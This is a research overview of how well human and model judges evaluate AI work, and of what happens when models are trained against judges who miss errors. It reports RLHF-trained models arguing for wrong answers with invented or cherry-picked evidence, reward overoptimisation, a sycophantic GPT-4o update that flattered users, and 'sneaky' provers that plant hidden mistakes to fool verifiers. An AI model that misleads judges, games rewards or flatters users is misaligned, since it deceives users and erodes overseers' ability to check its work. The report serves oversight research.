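The largest comparison is by Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They had professional translators re-rate ten sets of translations, including human ones, in each of two language pairs from the 2020 WMT competition. Some of these professionals used an error-marking scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The rater highlights each error, up to five per passage, and labels its severity and its type, such as mistranslation, grammar or awkward style. A major error adds 5 points, a minor one adds 1, and a minor punctuation slip adds 0.1. A passage too garbled to analyse gets 25. The final score is the average across raters, and lower is better.

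In the earlier German example, translating "eventuell" as "eventually" would probably lose 5 points because it changes the meaning, while a correct but slightly clumsy translation would lose 1. MQM has since become a common standard for testing automatic metrics at WMT, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023).

The table shows where each group of raters ranked the human translations. The original WMT raters were crowd workers for Chinese to English, and a mix of researchers and translators for English to German.

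| Human translation | Original WMT raters | Crowd workers (0–6 scale) | Professionals (0–6 scale) | Professionals (MQM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, A | not rated | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese to English, B | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| English to German, A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English to German, B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English to German, paraphrased | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |

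Both panels of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. One panel used the same 0–6 scale as the crowd workers, so the scale does not explain the difference between the two groups' results. However, three professionals rated each passage, while only one crowd worker did. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers' average scores all fell between 4.83 and 5.11. The professionals' averages ranged from 3.89 to 4.34, with a clear gap between the two human translations and the best machine translation. Judges who miss errors tend to give high scores that differ little between good and bad work.

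Linguists produced the paraphrased German translation by rewording an existing human translation as much as they could. The original raters ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues suggest that less expert raters prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate. If so, novice raters, like BLEU, can score an unusual but correct answer too low.

Compared with human translators, the machines were weakest on meaning. In German, they lost 4.3 times as many points for mistranslation but only 2.3 times as many for grammar. The less expert raters were therefore probably overlooking wrong meanings in sentences that read well. Machines have improved since, and by 2025 the human references at WMT often ranked below the top group. The professionals' preference for human work is therefore dated, but they may still be better at finding errors.

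### Science questions and fiction

A search engine and plenty of time do not make up for missing training. GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists designed so that a web search would not reveal the answer. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were studying for a PhD in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting problems they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question.

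Guessing would score 25%, so the gap in knowledge between experts and non-experts is wider than the gap in their scores. If people either know the answer or guess evenly among the four options, someone who scores s knows a share (s − 0.25)/0.75 of the answers. This gives 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts, or 65% using the experts' higher score.

Choosing among four answers is a form of judging, since the task is to recognise the right one. The non-experts could seldom tell it from three plausible alternatives. GPQA's questions were written to be hard for non-experts, so the gap between them and experts would be narrower on ordinary questions. The gap is even wider on GPQA Diamond, a popular subset of 198 questions, but only because Diamond keeps questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

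Training also changes how readers judge fiction, which has no answer key. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and writers with a master's degree in creative writing compose passages in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Then 28 readers with the same training as the writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages without knowing which were AI-written. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers judged the AI passage better written about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57% of the time, going by the study's odds ratios.

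The trained readers marked passages down more when an automatic detector scored them as more recognisably machine-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers were much less sensitive to how machine-written a passage was. A reader can reasonably enjoy a cliché, so preferring the AI passage is not a mistake in the way that accepting a false proof is. The trained readers may have favoured their own kind of writing, since they were the writers from the same experiment, although nobody judged their own work.

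The trained readers' verdict changed when the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. They now preferred the AI passages 58% of the time, and general readers 70% of the time. The detector flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of the new ones. The new passages may have been better. The trained readers may also have relied partly on telltale signs of machine writing that the extra training removed.

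### What novices catch and what they miss

Novices are best at spotting errors that are visible on the page, such as a letter used with two meanings or a step that makes no sense to them. They can also recognise an argument of the wrong kind. Inglis and Alcock cite a 2010 study by Keith Weber in which few successful undergraduates accepted a list of examples as a proof, although many accepted invalid deductive arguments.

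Most of the errors that judges miss can be found only by comparing the text with something else. Judges have to check a claim against the facts and a translation against its source. To notice that a proof establishes the converse of the theorem, they have to go back to the theorem, and to notice that an app's name has changed partway through a text, they have to remember an earlier sentence.

Some of these errors are fairly easy to fix. Evaluators can show judges the whole document. Selden and Selden suspect that students could learn to check where a proof should begin and end without a deep understanding of the mathematics. False facts are harder to deal with. The GPQA non-experts could look up anything and still chose wrong answers about two-thirds of the time.

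### Errors that models make

The studies of physics, proofs and science questions all used material that people wrote. The students' false proofs were often untidy, which made readers suspicious. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so novices don't get that warning. Läubli and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that errors became harder to identify when neural networks made machine translation more fluent. The medical study described earlier gives similar evidence, since its participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers.

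Current models will not repeat all the errors of older ones. Microsoft's 2018 system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep an app's name consistent, but a current model can read the whole article. People and machines also tend to make different mistakes. In Freitag and colleagues' data, the machines mistranslated more, while the human translators more often added things not in the source. A judge who has learned to catch people's mistakes may therefore check a model's output for the wrong ones.

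The false proofs in these studies also contained honest mistakes, and nobody had selected the proofs for their power to convince. Training a model on judges' approval, however, can favour errors that judges overlook, and Leike warns that deliberately misleading work may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. These studies therefore probably understate how much a novice would miss in a capable model's output. Novices do have the advantage that they can question a model for as long as they like, and Selden and Selden's students judged much better after an hour of questions. But the students' interviewer knew which arguments were wrong and was not trying to win them over.

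## How far can expert judgement be trusted?

Experts catch more errors than novices do, so researchers usually treat expert verdicts as the final standard for checking novices and model judges. They seldom have an independent way to check the expert verdicts themselves. The available evidence suggests that experts reject weak work fairly well but are much less reliable at ranking good work, and the strongest models now produce a lot of good work.

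### Professionals as judges

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, relies on experts throughout. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew from their own jobs. For each task, they supplied the request, any files it needed and a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

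For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation made blinded pairwise comparisons, judging a model's work against the human version without knowing which was which. The human version is still a reference, but a model doesn't automatically lose points for departing from it, because the grader may prefer the departure. The drawback is that each comparison took more than an hour on average.

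Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested. Graders rated 47.6% of its work at least as good as the professional's. It was strongest on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, so graders who cared only about accuracy might have ranked it above Claude.

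Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement between graders by scoring each verdict 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost, then subtracting the difference between two graders' scores from 1. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with 50% for graders who flip coins. When other professionals re-examined comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they favoured GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings and judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29%.

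Graders agreed most about the weakest models, partly because chance agreement is higher when one side usually wins. GPT-4o beat the professional only 12.5% of the time. Leaving ties aside, two graders who each picked its work at random at that rate would agree in 78% of cases (0.125² + 0.875²). Graders tend to agree less as models approach the professionals' level, because chance agreement falls toward 50% and fewer cases are easy.

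Expert grading is slow, and some of the newest work with GDPval uses a model instead. *Joules-to-GDP* (October 2026), which studies how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare models' work with the human versions. Its judgements matched those of human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (71.9%). That seems similar to the rate at which experts agree with each other, but with so few comparisons the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 84%.

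GDPval has also become less prominent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists an adapted version as an additional test outside the company's main index. The results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, include no GDPval score.

### Research ideas before and after testing

Experts who judge a research proposal have to predict how the research will turn out, whereas GDPval's graders could inspect finished work. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in language technology to each write one idea for a new way of prompting a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated thousands of ideas on the same topics and ranked them, and the study used 49 of the top-ranked ones. For a third set, one of the authors picked 49 AI ideas by hand. In all, 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews.

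The reviewers rated the ideas that the AI ranked highest as more novel than the human ones (5.64 against 4.84 out of 10), but the overall scores, 4.85 and 4.68, did not differ significantly. The human ideas were probably not the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers had thought of theirs on the spot. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with those for feasibility (0.10).

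In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the finished projects blind.

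| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on each measure, while the human ideas lost at most 0.6. This difference was statistically significant on all four measures. The human ideas also ended with higher scores on all four, but that lead is not significant when each idea counts once.

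Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers who saw results noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, heavy computing requirements, and little or no improvement. One reviewer had been impressed by an AI proposal's plan to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used a model judge instead, and a later reviewer called this a weakness. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but excluding those ideas did not change the study's conclusions.

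Luck may explain part of the 1.9-point fall, perhaps half a point. The 24 AI ideas first averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for the AI ideas in the original study, and unusually high scores tend to drop on a second measurement. The ideas also came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so their scores are a poor guide to the ideas of current models. The finding about the reviewers is more likely to last. They were qualified and worked blind, but they still overrated the AI ideas because a proposal does not contain the evidence needed to judge it.

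### Two committees, the same papers

Reviewers of finished papers have that evidence, but they still often disagree. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%) in 2014. In the 2021 repeat, they split on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have split on 35.1%. In both years, about half the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

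The committees agreed even less about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or other special recognition and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. That agreement was 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for their decisions to accept or reject.

Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they looked up citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Rejected papers with higher review scores tended to gain more citations, but the scores of accepted papers had no significant relation to citations. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and any relation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are similar. Still, the results suggest that reviewers are better at filtering out weak papers than at ranking strong ones. If this is true of other kinds of work, expert rankings will become less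 reliable as models improve.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score reflects the individual reviewer. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

After differences in leniency were removed, the quality that reviewers agreed on and their individual opinions each accounted for about half of the variation. Averaging more reviews reduces the effect of individual opinions, but not of mistakes that reviewers share, because the model includes those in the quality they agree on.

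### When experts know that an AI did the work

Nobody told the judges in these studies whose work they were assessing. An experiment with teachers shows why this matters. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise, a list marking each of its five parts as correct or incorrect, and a recommended grade of 5 out of 10. The recommendation was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct parts, which deserved an 8, and the others saw one with one correct part, which deserved a 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and the rest read that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered their own grade.

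The teachers corrected unfairly low grade recommendations less when they believed the recommendations came from an AI. Their grades were then an average of 1.59 points away from the fair grade, compared with 1.39 when they believed the recommendations came from a colleague. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the recommendations were too lenient, their supposed source made no significant difference.

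Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they thought it was competent. This explanation is less certain, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague whether the grade was harsh or lenient, and they gave these ratings only after grading. It is also worrying that under both labels, teachers' grades were between 1.4 and 1.9 points off on average, even though the list showed them which parts were correct.

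The experiment is a strong argument for blinding graders to the source of each output. The effect of an AI label depended on whether the recommended grade was too high or too low, so evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Blinding takes more than removing names, because the text itself can reveal the source. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Si and colleagues had a model rewrite all the research ideas in one style, and in a small test, experts then distinguished AI ideas from human ones with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Rewriting suits research proposals, where style matters little, but rewriting a slide deck would remove part of what graders are supposed to judge.

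Blinding is less suitable for studying supervision. People who supervise an AI system normally know that it did the work, and they may defer to it for that reason. An experiment that hides the source would miss errors caused by this deference.

### What agreement between judges shows

Evaluators often cite agreement between judges as evidence that the judgements are sound. A common correction for chance is

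corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is taken as 50%, GDPval's raw agreement of 71% gives a chance-corrected agreement of (0.71 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.42. The NeurIPS committees of 2021 had higher raw agreement, but their chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.35.

The rate at which graders agree, even after correction, differs from the rate at which they are right. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, and each grader finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two graders then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 71% of the time and do better than chance, q is about 82%, and a majority of three graders would be right about 92% of the time.

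Now suppose that a fifth of the comparisons involve an error that makes the worse output look better, so that each grader judges those comparisons wrongly 82% of the time. Two graders still agree in 71% of all comparisons, but each is now right only 69% of the time. Adding graders makes the majority right more often on the other four-fifths but wrong more often on this fifth, so the panel can never be right more than 80% of the time. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

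Cortes and Lawrence give a simpler example. If two committees both chose papers by the number of works each paper cites, they would agree perfectly, but their decisions would still be poor. A less extreme case occurred in 2021, when the two committees each reached a unanimous verdict on 24 papers, but the verdicts were opposite. Anyone who had seen only one committee's decision would have thought the case was clear. The reviewers within each committee had discussed the papers, so their opinions were not independent.

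Judges can also share a bias even when they often disagree. In the first study of research ideas, Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to identify the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The other group's scores matched this division only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet, on average, reviewers favoured the AI ideas that later did worse. Averaging many reviews removed much of the random disagreement but not this shared bias.

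Judges sometimes disagree because one of them has missed an error. In 2021, for example, the conference rejected four papers for a fatal flaw although one of the committees had recommended accepting them. But disagreement can also be harmless, as when judges see the same strengths and weaknesses but one cares most about novelty and another about rigour. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, although they must have known the papers well. Cortes and Lawrence recommend clearer criteria for each aspect of a paper, which would make it easier to tell a missed error from a difference in priorities.

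### Testing other methods against experts

Expert error also limits how well researchers can test methods for supervising stronger models. They cannot tell whether a method leads novices to the right verdict unless they know that verdict, so they choose tasks on which experts are reliable, such as the TASTE research proposals and the GPQA Diamond science questions. This leaves out the tasks on which experts are divided or mistaken, where people would most need help.

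A method that perfectly reproduced the scores reviewers gave the research proposals in 2024 would have passed any test against those reviewers, while overrating the AI ideas exactly as they did. The mistake became apparent only after 43 researchers had each spent about 100 hours trying the ideas out. Validating a method where experts are reliable leaves it untested on the cases they misjudge. Testing it on those cases requires evidence the experts did not have, such as how the work turned out in practice.

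## What happens when a model is trained against judges who miss errors?

Errors that judges miss make an evaluation misleading but don't change the model. If developers train the model on the same verdicts, as in RLHF, it can make those errors more often while its scores improve.

### How training concentrates hidden errors

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 60 are correct, 30 are obviously wrong and 10 are wrong but convincing. A judge approves 90% of the correct outputs, 20% of the obviously wrong ones and 90% of the convincing ones, which makes 54 + 6 + 9 = 69 approvals. The 69% approval rate is tolerable as a measurement. It overstates the model's accuracy by nine percentage points, but it would overstate a similar model's accuracy by about as much, so a comparison between the two could still be correct.

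The harm comes from the judge disproportionately approving convincing errors. These make up 10 of the 40 errors (25%) but 9 of the 15 the judge approves (60%). If developers train the model to reproduce the approved outputs, the next round starts with that mix, and the judge selects from it again.

| Rounds of training | Correct outputs | Convincing errors, share of all outputs | Convincing errors, share of all errors | Outputs approved | False approval rate |
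|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 25% | 69% | 38% |
| 1 | 78% | 13% | 60% | 84% | 62% |
| 2 | 84% | 14% | 87% | 89% | 81% |
| 3 | 85% | 14% | 97% | 90% | 88% |

Training makes the model more accurate by removing the obvious errors. But accuracy can't rise above 86%, because the judge approves correct outputs and convincing errors at the same rate, so their ratio stays at six to one. The judge also becomes much less useful, catching most of the errors at the start but accepting nearly nine in ten of those that remain.

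The outcome would be worse if the judge slightly preferred the convincing errors. If it approved 95% of those errors, accuracy would peak at 83% after three rounds and then fall, while the approval rate kept rising. After 34 rounds, convincing errors would outnumber correct outputs.

### Optimising a learned reward too far

In RLHF, the reward model adds its own mistakes to the judges'. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage these added mistakes do. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against these smaller models.

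One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest learned reward. The true reward then followed the formula

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is zero, although the learned reward is still rising. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall in the true reward.

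The fall suggests that the reward model's mistakes are worse among the answers it scores highest. Random mistakes would not explain it. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent noise, with the true reward and the noise normally distributed and equally variable, true reward would still rise by half a point on average for each extra point of learned reward.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied the effect of data more closely, using a judge with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. By that formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about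 a quarter. Developers with little data should therefore stop optimising early.

In both studies, the large reward model's scores were correct by definition. Training on more comparisons makes the learned reward match the judge more closely, including on errors the judge misses. Measuring the harm from those missed errors requires human judges and questions with known answers.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

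Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answers. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithm problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every official test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

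The trained models had about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, one version was trained against a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Instead, the programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest official tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a couple of simple tests.

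Human judges then assessed answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after the training. For the reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. They could consult the passage but didn't have time to read all of it. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

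| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | False approval rate, before → after | Judges' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise reflects more persuasive wrong answers, not a different set of questions. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance after training. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not careless.

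On the reading task, the original model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by starting to defend one option and ending up defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and backed its claims with invented or selectively chosen evidence. When asked what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, it wrongly answered that publishers would have more funds, citing figures on gains to the British and American economies. The figures don't measure publishers' income, but a judge wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

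The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on their own tests. Training had also removed the kinds of mistake that people look for. In one case, the program written after training passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but typically failed a judge's first test.

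As a check, the researchers also trained models on true correctness. Accuracy rose, and the false approval rate increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### The dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the reading experiment was unrealistic. They found in the code that training cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, which left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model did not see the passage. Training therefore could not teach the model to answer correctly, and the reward could only favour arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

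They then reran the general-reward version with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the learned reward increased. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The original team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*. They say that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate hurried judges who can't check a long article. An appendix to their paper lists the reward model's inputs and omits the passage, but the paper does not discuss this choice or mention shortening the inputs.

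The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this result, but it does not overturn the finding about people. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and the original study's judges did approve more wrong answers. The critique also affects the programming result less. Training cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

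Neither team tested the case closest to supervising a more capable model, in which the model has access to the whole passage but the reward model doesn't. Such a model could learn to answer correctly, but its reward would still depend on how convincing its answers sounded.

### Flattery

Training on approval can also make a model flatter its users. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it endorses a user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

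The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explained, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company's own tests missed the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in trials rated it favourably, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. User approval had been both a training signal and a test, so the test was ill-suited to revealing the effects of the training.

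*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training has this effect. In the paper's model of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a language model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers always score one point higher than corrections. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 4. With β = 1, training multiplies these odds by e, or about 2.7, so the model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 65% of the time. If corrections score higher, the same training makes agreement rarer.

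To see which case is more common, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

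The 30–40% figure shows that public reward models still often favour the wrong answer when a user believes it. It doesn't measure how often a chatbot flatters people, because the researchers told the model which side to take.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, since people tend to favour answers that match their beliefs. They have not tested this, but thumbs-up ratings are this kind of feedback. They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. This requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

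### Training models to be easy to check

Rewarding only correct answers avoids these problems where the answers are known, but it can make a model's work harder to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became more accurate but began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less optimised model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

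To counter this, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover–verifier game. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, earns reward for writing solutions that the verifier scores highly, which must be correct when it plays a "helpful" role and incorrect when it plays a "sneaky" one. The researchers add the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data before the next round, so tricks that worked once tend to stop working.

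In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then calculated 5 × 9 as 36. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and did the remaining arithmetic correctly, reaching 75. A reader can find the first mistake by checking the arithmetic, but has to go back to the question to find the second.

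Over the rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. Contractors became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Both trends suggest that solutions that convince a small verifier also tend to convince people.

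The solutions became clearer, but accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when the model was rewarded for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the method and 80% for rewarding correctness alone. The method also needs known answers to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Where nobody has those answers, developers would have to hope that clear writing carries over from subjects where they do. Kirchner and colleagues did not test this, since they used only one fairly easy set of problems.

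When the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, as a model is in ordinary RLHF, its accuracy eventually fell below 20% in the early rounds. Retraining the verifier on these failures generally made it harder to fool. But in another flawed pilot study, people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the final answer. In their experiment with small models, the solver was correct on 57.0% of problems and the rewritten solutions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the usual way. That prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for some of the gap. Kim and Lee did not test whether people judge the rewritten solutions more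 accurately.

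## What have sandwiching experiments shown?

Developers can reward a model for reaching the right answers when they know them, but otherwise they depend on judges who may know less than the model. Sandwiching experiments measure how well such judges can supervise a model on tasks where researchers can check the results afterwards. Novices who work with a model usually do better than novices working alone, but in several experiments they did worse than if they had accepted everything the model told them.

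### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021. The name refers to the model's ability at some task, which falls between that of novices and that of experts. The novices try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything they have written. At the end, the experts judge how well the novices did.

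Bowman and colleagues explain sandwiching with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model was trained on far more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only sound advice from it, without consulting doctors or textbooks. They might ask each question in many different ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with sensible evidence. This could fail because a model can be consistently wrong, so doctors would then check how often it did.

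The ban on expert help matters because people supervising a model more capable than any expert will have nobody to ask. The novices are in the same position, except that experts can correct their mistakes afterwards.

A full research programme has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the novices adjust and test the model until they are convinced it does the task well. The experts then compare its work with that of a model they supervised themselves. Both groups started with the same model, so the comparison separates poor supervision from the model's own limits. In the outer loop, researchers revise the supervision method and run the inner loop again. Finally, they judge whether any method of that kind is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how harmful the failures would be.

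The programme would succeed if it produced a method that novices could apply correctly on the first attempt, without expert feedback, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. That would give some grounds for using the method where no expert can check the result. One good result on one task shows much less, especially if researchers have revised the method many times to suit that task.

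### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues tested a simplified form of the proposal in 2022. Their novices could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of four-option questions drawn largely from practice exams for school pupils, university students and professionals. The other used QuALITY, the reading-comprehension questions described in the previous section. Its stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question.

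Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each of the two tasks, MMLU and QuALITY. The researchers left the strongest person in each group out of the results. Without help, one had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, both higher than the model's best score on the same task. Each of the other eight answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

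The model was a 52-billion-parameter chatbot that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything, and could reset the conversation to keep it from sticking to its earlier statements. After each question, they saw the correct answer.

| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best setting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
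| Novice with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four novices with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

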